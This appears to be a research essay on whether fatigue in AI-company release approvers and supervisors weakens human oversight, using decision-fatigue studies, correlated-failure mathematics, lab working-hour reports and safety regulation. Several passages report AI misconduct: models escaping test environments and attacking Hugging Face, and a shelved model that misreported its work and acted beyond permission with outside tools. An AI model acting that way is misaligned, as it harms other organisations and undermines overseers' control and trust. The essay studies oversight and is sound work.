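Several studies of medical staff also found that decisions change during the day. Emil Persson and colleagues found that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled about 40% of their first patients for an operation, but only about 20% of their last patients half a day later. Linder and colleagues, cited in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, found that family doctors prescribed antibiotics more often as their shifts went on. The usual explanation is that writing a prescription takes less effort than persuading a patient that they don't need one. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*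 (2019) reports on about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at a Scottish telephone helpline. The longer the nurses had gone without a break, the more often they chose the cautious option of having the caller see someone the same day.

Researchers attribute all these changes to decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears people down and leads them to choose easier options. But the surgeons recommended less treatment, the doctors prescribed more and the nurses became more cautious. If surgeons had operated on more patients late in the day, someone could have argued that agreeing to operate was easier than explaining a refusal. Because decision fatigue could explain either result, neither would give it much support.

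Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to avoid this problem by having a journal accept their predictions and analysis plan before they had access to the data. The records covered 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses at a Swedish medical helpline, who used a five-point scale to rate how urgently each caller needed care. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

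In a simple comparison by time of day, nurses gave the highest rating to about 15% of callers at eight in the morning, 19% at six in the evening and 21% at midnight. This fits the first prediction, but people who call at midnight may be more seriously ill, or have nowhere else to go because their local clinic is closed.

The researchers therefore compared nurses who were taking calls at the same time. In the early afternoon, some nurses were near the end of a morning shift while others had just started. The first group had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the second. Both groups took calls from the same queue, so they should have dealt with similar patients.

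The tired nurses' ratings were only 0.07 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The tired nurses were also about as likely as the others to choose their usual rating. A second comparison, between busy periods immediately before and after breaks, showed small differences in the opposite direction from the predictions. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

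This is strong evidence that a normal working day did not make these nurses noticeably more cautious or more dependent on habit, but much weaker evidence about an approver who has slept five hours a night for several nights. Andersson and colleagues did not measure sleep or fatigue, and nurses may have felt fine after 6.5 hours on the morning shift. The nurses also used software that guided them through each call, which may have kept their decisions consistent.

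The study also could not show whether the nurses made more mistakes, because it compared average ratings without checking how ill the callers turned out to be. If a tired nurse rates some urgent cases too low and an equal number of minor cases too high, her average can stay the same even though she has become worse at telling the two apart. This loss of sensitivity seems a more likely result of sleep loss than a shift in average ratings.

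### When difficult cases keep people up late

Records from AI companies would be even harder to interpret than the helpline's, because difficult cases can make approvers tired. A release with worrying test results leads to more tests and arguments than a straightforward one, so the decision may come at the end of several long days.

Suppose an approver is equally strict whether she is tired or rested, and approves 90% of routine requests and 50% of difficult ones. During the day, she decides 80 routine requests and 20 difficult ones, and approves 82 in total. Late at night, she decides 20 routine requests and 80 difficult ones, and approves 58. Someone who compared only the two totals would wrongly conclude that tiredness makes her stricter.

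The same mix of cases could hide a dangerous change. If tiredness led her to approve 70% of the difficult requests instead of 50%, she would approve 74 requests at night. That is still fewer than during the day, so she would seem more careful even though she had become less careful. Comparing only the difficult requests from day and night would reveal the change, but somebody would have to classify them reliably, and a tired approver might record a difficult request as routine.

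Workload causes a similar problem. In a busy week, an approver sleeps less, decides more cases and has less time for each. If she makes more mistakes, the records alone can't show whether lack of sleep or lack of time caused them. Researchers can separate these causes by changing people's schedules, as they have done in trials of doctors' working hours.

Field data are most informative when chance determines who handles which case, as it more or less did at the Swedish helpline. A company could do something similar by sending each agent's request to whichever supervisor is free. With thousands of requests, it could compare tired and rested supervisors on similar cases, including some known to be unsafe.

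Release decisions are too few and too different from one another for a comparison to show whether the approvers' condition affected them. After a harmful release, investigators could find out how long each approver had slept, as the Commission's staff tried to do for the managers at Marshall, but they would still have to guess what a rested approver would have decided.

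## How much can a shared condition weaken several approvals?

Companies ask several people to approve a release to guard against one person's lapse in judgment. This works well if the approvers make their mistakes at different times. If they have all worked the same late nights, they are likely to be at their worst together, and a second or third approval adds less safety than it seems to. To calculate how much less, we would need to know how often rested and tired approvers miss a danger. Nobody has measured that at an AI company, so any example has to use invented numbers.

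### Sensitivity and threshold as numbers

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, assigns separate numbers to an overseer's sensitivity and her approval threshold. It assumes that every case gives her an impression of how dangerous it is. For safe cases, these impressions form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For unsafe cases, they form a curve of the same width around a higher value, d′, which is her sensitivity. She blocks a case when her impression of danger is above her threshold, k. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

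miss rate = Φ(k − d′)

false alarm rate = Φ(−k)

Suppose an approver has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1, midway between the two curves. She misses 15.9% of unsafe cases and blocks 15.9% of safe ones. If her threshold rises to 1.5, she misses 30.9% of unsafe cases and blocks 6.7% of safe ones. If her sensitivity instead drops to 1.5 and her threshold stays midway between the curves, now at 0.75, she misses 22.7% of unsafe cases and blocks 22.7% of safe ones.

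An instruction to be stricter could correct the shifted threshold. Moving the threshold back to 1 returns both error rates to 15.9%. The same instruction works badly for an approver who has lost sensitivity, because she has to lower her threshold to 0.5 to bring her misses down to 15.9%, and she then blocks 30.9% of safe cases. She needs something that helps her tell safe cases from unsafe ones, such as sleep, more time or clearer evidence.

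People in other jobs have confused a changed threshold with a loss of sensitivity. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer defective items as their shift goes on. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), this usually happens because their threshold changes, and remedies for that would fail if they were losing sensitivity. Instructions can also change a threshold. A judge's definition of reasonable doubt can make jurors more or less willing to convict, but it doesn't make them better at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones.

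A company can calculate an overseer's sensitivity from her record if it knows which cases were unsafe:

d′ = z(share of unsafe cases blocked) − z(share of safe cases blocked)

Here z reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the bell curve. The supervisor who reviewed 100 requests from an agent had a sensitivity of 2.12 when rested. It dropped to 1.09 when she blocked fewer unsafe requests and more safe ones, but was almost the same, 2.09, when she only became more lenient. If she approves half the requests unread, the formula gives 1.39, although her judgment is unchanged. So a company should check whether a supervisor opened the requests before concluding that her judgment has declined.

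The formula also assumes that overseers' impressions of safe cases vary as much as their impressions of unsafe ones. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this assumption particularly doubtful for some tasks, and yes-or-no answers can't test it. A company would learn more by asking overseers to rate how dangerous each case seems.

### Two approvers on the same bad night

Suppose a company releases a model only if two approvers both agree, so that an unsafe model gets through only if both of them miss the danger. Call an approver's miss rate m. It depends on her condition, and both approvers are always in the same condition. If they otherwise make their mistakes independently, the chance that both miss is m² on any given night. Over many nights, it is the average of m², which is always equal to:

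P(both miss) = (average of m)² + variance of m

The variance measures how much the miss rate differs across conditions. If approvers are equally reliable in every condition, the variance is zero and the chance that both miss is the average miss rate squared. Otherwise, the chance that both miss is higher.

In an invented example, approvers miss 5% of dangers when rested and 40% when impaired, and they are impaired 20% of the time:

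average miss rate = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 12%

P(both miss) = 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.40² = 3.4%

Someone who knew only the average miss rate and assumed independence would expect both approvers to miss in 1.44% of cases (0.12²). The true figure is 1.96 percentage points higher, and that difference is the variance of the miss rate. Someone who had tested the approvers only when they were rested would expect 0.25%, about a fourteenth of the true figure.

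| Number of approvers | All miss, shared condition | All miss, if independent | All miss, predicted from rested tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 1.44% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1.29% | 0.17% | 0.01% |

A second approver still cuts the company's misses from 12% to 3.4%, and a third cuts them to 1.29%. Each helps less than it would if approvers missed dangers independently, because impaired nights make up a fifth of all nights but account for 94% of the cases in which both approvers miss. Learning that the first approver missed a danger raises the chance that the night was impaired from 20% to 67%, and the chance that the second approver missed it too from 12% to 28%.

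The same calculation applies to one supervisor who reviews two requests on the same night. If an agent can do serious harm only when she approves two unsafe steps, she has two chances to stop it. But she is in the same condition both times, so with these miss rates she would miss both steps in 3.4% of cases.

### Programs and pumps that fail together

Engineers worked out this mathematics for machines. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each result. It seemed natural to assume that programs written independently would also fail independently.

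In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs by different teams tend to fail on the same ones. Failures are independent on average only if every input is equally likely to make a randomly chosen program fail. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

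The difference can be much larger for rare failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions voting together reduce failures about a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than a hundred thousandfold. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions.

If most programs fail on a particular input, adding more versions to a vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A panel of approvers that decides by majority has the same weakness. If each member misses a danger 60% of the time on a very bad night, a panel of three misses it 65% of the time. Giving every member a veto avoids this problem but blocks more safe models. If three approvers each wrongly block 15.9% of safe models independently, together they block 40%.

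A hardware model that Hughes developed separately in 1987 is a closer comparison for tired approvers. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains it with two emergency cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone. If one fails to start, the surroundings are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, either both pumps work or both fail, so the second adds no protection.

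Nuclear risk analysts call this common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks analysts to identify groups of components that could easily fail together, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Approvers at one AI company would fit that description fairly well, since they share an employer, a launch date and late meetings. The NRC also warns that analysts can overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, which can distort decisions about risk.

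One common method uses a beta factor, the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. Littlewood cites hardware data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. A beta factor of about 0.21 would reproduce the 3.4% in the invented example. That is within the range for hardware, but the hardware data don't show whether the example is realistic for people.

Littlewood adds that making each component more reliable may do little to reduce the failures they share. In the invented example, suppose that training reduces the approvers' miss rate from 5% to 1% when they are rested but doesn't help when they are impaired. Each approver's average miss rate falls from 12% to 8.8%, but the chance that both miss falls only from 3.4% to 3.2%.

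Two approvers may be in different states on the same night, for example if one went home early while the other stayed for the celebration. Littlewood extends the model to components that respond differently to the same surroundings by replacing the variance with the covariance, which measures how much two failure rates rise and fall together. If the approvers' miss rates have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss is 2.4%. The chance that both miss would be lower than independence predicts if one approver were usually rested when the other was tired.

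### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies even to well-rested approvers, because some dangers are hard for anyone to see. Suppose rested approvers miss 2% of obvious dangers and 32% of subtle ones, and one danger in ten is subtle. Their average miss rate is still 5%, but two of them both miss 1.06% of dangers, about four times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent.

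In a real company, the difficulty of a decision may matter more than the condition of the people approving it. The Challenger managers had long accepted O-ring damage, which was also a shared weakness and didn't depend on how they had slept. Approvers who read the same test summary can all miss a danger it leaves out. So a company whose approvers make the same mistakes shouldn't assume they were tired.

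Approvers may also be impaired more often when they face hard cases with subtle dangers, because worrying test results keep people at work late. Calculating as if difficulty and impairment were unrelated would then underestimate how often all the approvers miss a danger.

### What SPAR-H assumes about tired operators

Nuclear risk analysts have also tried to quantify human error. One of their best-known methods is SPAR-H, whose 2005 version the NRC published as NUREG/CR-6883. An analyst starts with a basic error rate of 1% for diagnosing a problem or 0.1% for carrying out an action, then multiplies it by a factor for each of eight influences, including available time, task complexity, stress and fitness for duty.

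High stress doubles the error rate and extreme stress multiplies it by 5. Degraded fitness for duty also multiplies it by 5, while an operator who is unfit for duty counts as certain to make an error. An operator with degraded fitness therefore has an error rate of 5% when diagnosing a problem, and one who is also under high stress has an error rate of 10%:

0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.10

These multipliers look more precise than they are. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the stress values to THERP, an older handbook of human error rates. According to THERP, there is little data on extreme stress, partly because exposing people to it in experiments would be unethical. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error rate of 25%, while SPAR-H's multiplier gives 5%.

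The evidence for the fitness multiplier is weaker still. The developers had little evidence for distinguishing levels of poor fitness when they released the first version in 1995, so they chose a cautious multiplier of 25 for anyone whose fitness was in doubt. In 1999, they added a level for degraded fitness with a multiplier of 5, slightly above the value in another method, HEART. An approver who has slept five hours a night since Sunday might have counted as 25 times as likely to make an error under the first version but only five times as likely under the second, and neither figure came from measuring people who had slept that little.

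Multiplying the factors is also an assumption. According to Boring and Blackman, SPAR-H's documentation warns that the influences may not combine in this way and may overlap. For example, too little sleep can make a person feel more stressed, so an analyst who applies a multiplier for each may count some of the same problem twice. Boring and Blackman say the method does not guarantee valid estimates, although they consider it useful for organising an analysis.

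The NRC acknowledges that many conventional methods of this kind lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainties are sometimes large enough to make regulatory decisions less reliable. Its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, draws on a large review of research on human performance and includes mental fatigue as a separate influence, with examples including long working hours and sleep deprivation.

An AI company would need to apply even a well-supported multiplier carefully. SPAR-H's basic error rate for diagnosis comes from an estimate for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to work out what has gone wrong, whereas an approver may have days and can ask for more time. The method also gives a single probability of error, so a company can't use it to predict whether a tired approver will miss more dangers, block more safe models or do both.

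### How far apart the miss rates would have to be

The invented example produces a large effect because impaired approvers miss eight times as many dangers as rested ones. With SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness, impairment would raise the miss rate from 5% to 25% instead of 40%. Two approvers would then both miss in 1.45% of cases, compared with 0.81% if their misses were independent.

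Sharing a milder impairment would make little difference. Suppose a bad night moves an approver's threshold by half a standard deviation, as in the signal detection example, raising the miss rate from 5% to 12.6%. Two approvers would then both miss in 0.52% of cases if they shared their bad nights, compared with 0.43% if their bad nights were independent. Raising the miss rate from 5% to 40% would take a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, nearly three times as large.

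We can't tell from the experiments on sleep and mood which of these cases is closest to the truth, because the participants weren't looking for dangers in a safety report. A shift as large as 1.4 standard deviations seems unlikely after a few short nights, since many of those experiments found little or no change in people's choices. A larger gap is more plausible for supervisors who have to notice a brief signal, since a night without sleep greatly increased lapses of attention. However, a supervisor often works alone, so there may be no second person who could miss the same signal.

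The calculation also assumes that approvers in the same condition decide separately, but in practice they talk to each other. If one remarks that the suspicious test runs were probably a fault in the test, the others may stop looking, and they are then more likely to all miss the danger than the formula predicts. But if one says that she has read the logs and doesn't like them, the others may look again, and a single alert person could prevent a mistake that the rest would have made.

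## What is known about approvers at AI companies, and do any rules address their condition?

Some people at the leading AI companies work 80 hours a week or more, and employees have described safety tests rushed to meet a launch date. But nobody seems to have published figures on how long release approvers work or sleep. Laws and company policies on oversight mostly concern overseers' skills, information and authority, and contain little about whether they are rested.

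### Working hours

Top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, according to the Wall Street Journal report *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025). *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (JL, 2025) reprints a longer text of the report, which quotes three people by name: Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic; Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind; and Aparna Chennapragada, a product executive at Microsoft. The text doesn't describe any of them as approving releases.

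The journalists don't say how many people they interviewed or where the range of 80 to 100 hours comes from. Their only measurements are corporate card payments, which show a surge in Saturday restaurant orders around San Francisco. They also say that the longest hours are concentrated among a fairly small group, many of whom improve the core models or build them into products. *Overwork is so back* (Axios, 2025) likewise describes a small set of highly paid experts. It is only a guess, but approvers may well keep similar hours, because they are senior and work closely with these people.

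In August 2026, the BBC published interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which TechSpot summarises. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development sprints could last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours a week. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* also attributes that figure to only some of the staff. A former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours most weeks, and described "crisis meetings" and going in at weekends to make sure nothing had broken. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and spokespeople for Google and Meta declined to comment.

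These figures are people's own estimates, and such estimates tend to be too high. Robinson and Bostrom (1994), in *The overestimated workweek?*, compared survey answers with time diaries and found the largest exaggerations among people who reported the longest weeks.

Even an accurate figure for working hours would not show how much someone sleeps. A 90-hour week leaves about 11 hours a day for everything else, so a person could sleep for seven hours and have four left for meals, travel and family. After a 100-hour week, the same amount of sleep would leave less than three hours a day. In the sleep experiments, people's decisions seemed to change after roughly four or more nights of four to five hours' sleep. A sprint of several weeks is long enough for that, but we can't tell whether people on a sprint sleep so little.

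The only person in TechSpot's summary who mentions sleep is Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026 and said his sleep and health had improved since then. He blamed the company for moving computing resources to AI projects, which led to failures elsewhere that engineers often had to fix overnight. His account is about the side effects of the AI race on other teams, not about the people who build or approve models.

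According to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, many of the people in the Wall Street Journal's report said that the pace had worn them down, but that they worked long hours by choice. Sewak said there was no "natural stopping point". Several researchers compared the situation to war, while Batson called his work the most interesting scientific question in the world. An approver in this environment could easily be both exhausted and elated, a combination that the experiments on sleep and mood rarely tested.

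The Wall Street Journal also describes a role closer to supervision, in which companies appoint "captains" to monitor a model's outputs closely for a short period before someone else takes over. Rotating the job could limit fatigue, although the journalists present it as a way to keep someone on duty at all times.

### Strain and judgment

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps train the Olmo language models, makes the most direct statement about judgment. In his Interconnects essay *Burning out*, he writes that his writing gets worse as he becomes more burnt out, and his "ability to spot technical dead ends goes with it". He compares AI research to his years as a competitive rower, and thinks a lack of rest can harm the mind sooner than the body.

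Spotting a dead end is partly like reviewing a release, because both require noticing that an encouraging result won't hold up. If Lambert is right about himself and the same happens to approvers, they would lose sensitivity. But he is one person judging his own work, and he measured neither his sleep nor his mistakes.

In *RSI's Human Factors*, an essay about AI systems that help to improve their successors, Lambert (2026) argues that ambition is a danger too, because a strong desire to win makes people less careful about safety and worse at matching their confidence to the evidence. He considers Anthropic less safe than OpenAI or Google's Gemini team because he thinks it is the most motivated of the three, but he has no measurements to support this ranking. Motivation can also lead people to do more safety work. Batson told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's concern with ethical AI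 was part of what drove him, and that he and his colleagues were trying to understand the models faster than the models changed.

People who test models have reported a different kind of strain. 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, summarises a Financial Times report that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter linked this partly to intensive testing before model releases and partly to how quickly the technology was improving and spreading.

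The institute's staff don't approve releases, but companies may use their findings. Exhaustion might make a tester overlook a problem, but anxiety might lead to more false alarms. Some testers were anxious about AI itself, and in the experiments on emotion, fear tended to make people more pessimistic about risks. The report doesn't show that strain had either effect.

### Testing to a launch date

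There is better evidence that launch dates have affected safety work, mostly at OpenAI. In October 2026, a member of its safety staff named Robinson resigned and criticised a culture of rapid development that Robinson thought made failures more likely, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson objected mainly to "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Because this practice is a deliberate policy, a well-rested approver who accepted it could still release a model that Robinson would hold back.

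A few days earlier, the New York Times had described a more specific case, which Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints in shortened form. Two employees emailed senior executives that they didn't think OpenAI was monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

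OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), though this position appears only in an AI-generated summary.

The employees had warned about monitoring, and the failure happened during testing, so better monitoring might have caught it earlier, though the emails don't prove this. Nothing in the emails suggests that the executives were tired. They cited the schedule, which would have been the same the next morning. In this respect the case resembles the Challenger launch, where managers had been making similar compromises for years.

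In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in time for a May launch, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

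The party is the detail most relevant to affective state. In the invented case, colleagues were already celebrating when the head of safety made her decision. At OpenAI, some people had reason to expect a celebration before they had seen any results. That expectation might have made bad results less welcome, but the Washington Post's sources complained about having too little time, not about their colleagues' good mood.

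None of these accounts separates the effects of time pressure from those of fatigue. Giving reviewers more time might eliminate both, but that would not show which had done more harm.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI has also held back a model that it had aimed to launch in October 2026. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

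Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

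The second problem resembles the one the head of safety dismissed in the invented case, where a model tried to open files it had no permission to read. OpenAI's approvers had much the same reasons to be pleased with their model as she did, and their launch was only days or weeks away, but they still said no. So approvers don't always say yes when a model is capable or a deadline is near.

This was only one decision, though, and it came after a summer in which OpenAI's models had attacked other companies. Another incident would have been very damaging. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. The article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.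 It also describes executives who want governments or rivals to impose restraint because they think they can't safely slow down alone. If the pressure comes mainly from competition, better sleep won't remove it.

The people who assess OpenAI's models have also been reorganised, although what changed is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, senior people in different areas now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Specialists in separate teams may be less likely to have a bad week at the same time, but if one person has to combine their findings, that person's workload matters more.

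### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It applies to high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and not to a company's decision to release a frontier model. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological weakness the article names.

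Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Hallsworth complains in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the Act contains nothing about whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job, or how long they can keep it up. He is wrong about skills, since Article 26 requires competence and training, but right that neither article has requirements for rest, breaks or working hours. A regulator could perhaps argue that a supervisor who is falling asleep can't oversee a system effectively, or that "support" includes enough colleagues to allow for breaks, but the two articles don't settle either point.

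Article 14 requires something like the double approval discussed earlier for one type of system, which identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's mistake, but two officers at the end of the same night shift would satisfy the rule.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery or medical devices.

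The release of a frontier model falls under a different part of the Act, on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under the code's safety chapter, they should promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions about risk and giving them enough independence and the right incentives to avoid excessive risks. This could help an employee who thinks that a launch is being rushed. But these measures address pressure and incentives, and a company could follow every example in the code even if its approvers were sleeping five hours a night.

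### American laws and the White House Accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing the release decision. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious public danger.

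After such an incident, the developer must briefly describe it to the state and report when it occurred, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to report how long the approvers had been awake. The mandatory report might therefore contain nothing that helps investigators judge whether the approvers' condition mattered, even after a disaster.

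New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both laws mostly let companies decide how their internal reviews work. A developer could include rest rules in its framework, which would make them a public commitment, but neither law requires it to.

More detailed federal standards may follow. Minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Nobody outside the process can know yet whether the standards will cover the condition of staff, but it would be a little surprising if they did, because internal controls usually concern who may authorise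 what and who checks it.

### Standards and company frameworks

The main international standard for managing AI in an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, requires people whose work affects the organisation's AI performance to be competent through education, training or experience. ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management in general, comes closer to addressing workers' condition. A note in its section on the working environment mentions reducing stress and preventing burnout. The note is guidance, not a requirement, but it shows that a general standard can acknowledge these problems without regulating workers' personal habits.

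The requirements described earlier, from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, cover the evidence, who may approve it and, at Anthropic, which interests disqualify an outside reviewer. A company can meet all of them even if its approvers have slept for only three hours.

One rule allows for a person who isn't paying attention by automatically pausing OpenAI's training runs when nobody acknowledges an alert. There is no obvious equivalent for a release, where the approvers are present and have to approve it.

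Published frameworks don't describe everything a company does. Managers may send an exhausted colleague home or move a decision to the morning without a written rule. AI companies may also have unpublished rules on shifts and overtime. But outsiders can't rely on practices they don't know about, and informal habits are easiest to drop during the busiest weeks.

### Working-time law

Federal employment law in the United States doesn't fill the gap. The Fair Labor Standards Act sets no limit on how many hours an adult may work, so an AI company breaks no federal limit when an employee works 90 hours in a week. Many well-paid professionals and executives also aren't entitled to overtime pay.

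European rules are formally stricter. The EU's Working Time Directive limits the average week to 48 hours and requires 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has similar rules but lets employees opt out of the weekly limit. The directive allows countries to exempt managing executives and other people who control their own working time from both the weekly limit and the daily rest requirement. An engineer who prepares the evidence for a release may therefore have a legal right to daily rest that the executive who approves it lacks.

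## What do nuclear power, aviation and medicine require of their staff, and does it work?

American nuclear plants and passenger airlines limit how long safety-critical staff may work and let them say they are too tired to continue. Teaching hospitals limit the hours of doctors in training. How much the public gains from these limits is uncertain. In the best-known trial, doctors on shorter shifts made fewer serious errors, but two much larger trials found no measurable harm to patients from longer shifts. The rules apply mostly to the people who do the work, and less often to the executives who authorise it.

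### Hours in nuclear plants

In the late 1980s, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, introduced fitness-for-duty rules that required drug and alcohol tests, because Congress was worried about illegal drug use by plant workers. Barry Quigley, a worker at an Illinois plant, petitioned the NRC in 1999 to limit working hours as well, to 60 a week, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. The NRC added rules on fatigue in 2008, as part of 10 CFR Part 26.

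The limits in force in July 2026 appear in eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations:

- Nobody in a covered job may work more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, or 72 hours in any seven days.
- Workers must have at least 10 hours off between shifts, or 8 when a crew is changing its schedule, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days.
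- Plants must also either give a minimum number of days off or keep each person's average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

For the first 60 days of an outage, when a reactor shuts down for refuelling or repairs, plants may relax the last requirement to three days off in every 15 for operators working on the outage. The 72-hour limit still applies, so the 80-hour weeks that journalists have reported at AI companies would normally be illegal for a reactor operator even during an outage.

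eCFR's *§ 26.4 FFD program applicability to categories of individuals* lists five groups of covered workers: people who operate safety-significant equipment or direct its operation on site, people who maintain it or direct its maintenance on site, security staff, some members of the fire brigade, and the radiation and chemistry staff each shift needs for emergencies. NRC staff explain in *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* that coverage depends on a person's duties and access to the plant, not on who employs them.

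A plant can waive the limits for someone only if a manager decides this is necessary to keep the plant safe or secure. eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* then requires a trained supervisor to meet the worker no more than four hours before the additional work begins, and to consider the time of day and the worker's hours over at least the past 14 days. Restarting the reactor on schedule would not be a good enough reason for a waiver, and if an AI company copied this rule, neither would meeting a launch date.

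The NRC has been more flexible than the waiver rule suggests. It gave the Palisades plant in Michigan a one-time exemption that let some staff work the longer outage hours for up to 60 days from January 6, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026) describes another one-time exemption there for March and April.

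In June, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security and fitness requirements with a "performance-based framework". The law firm Pillsbury explains that plants could use other fatigue controls for up to 60 days if outside conditions forced staff to stay on site. The NRC aimed to have its wider set of new rules ready by November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

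### Declaring oneself too tired

A person can stay within every limit on working hours and still be exhausted. eCFR's *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments* forbids a plant to conclude that someone is fit for work solely because their hours were legal. The regulation therefore also relies on what workers and their colleagues notice.

Nuclear plant workers may tell a supervisor that they are too tired to do their job safely. The plant must then either give them at least 10 hours off or have a trained person assess their fatigue face to face. Under eCFR's *§ 26.209 Self-declarations*, workers who report fatigue while on a waiver of the work-hour limits must normally stop covered work immediately. But eCFR's *§ 26.203 General provisions* requires plants to describe how they may discipline workers after a fatigue assessment, which could discourage some from speaking up.

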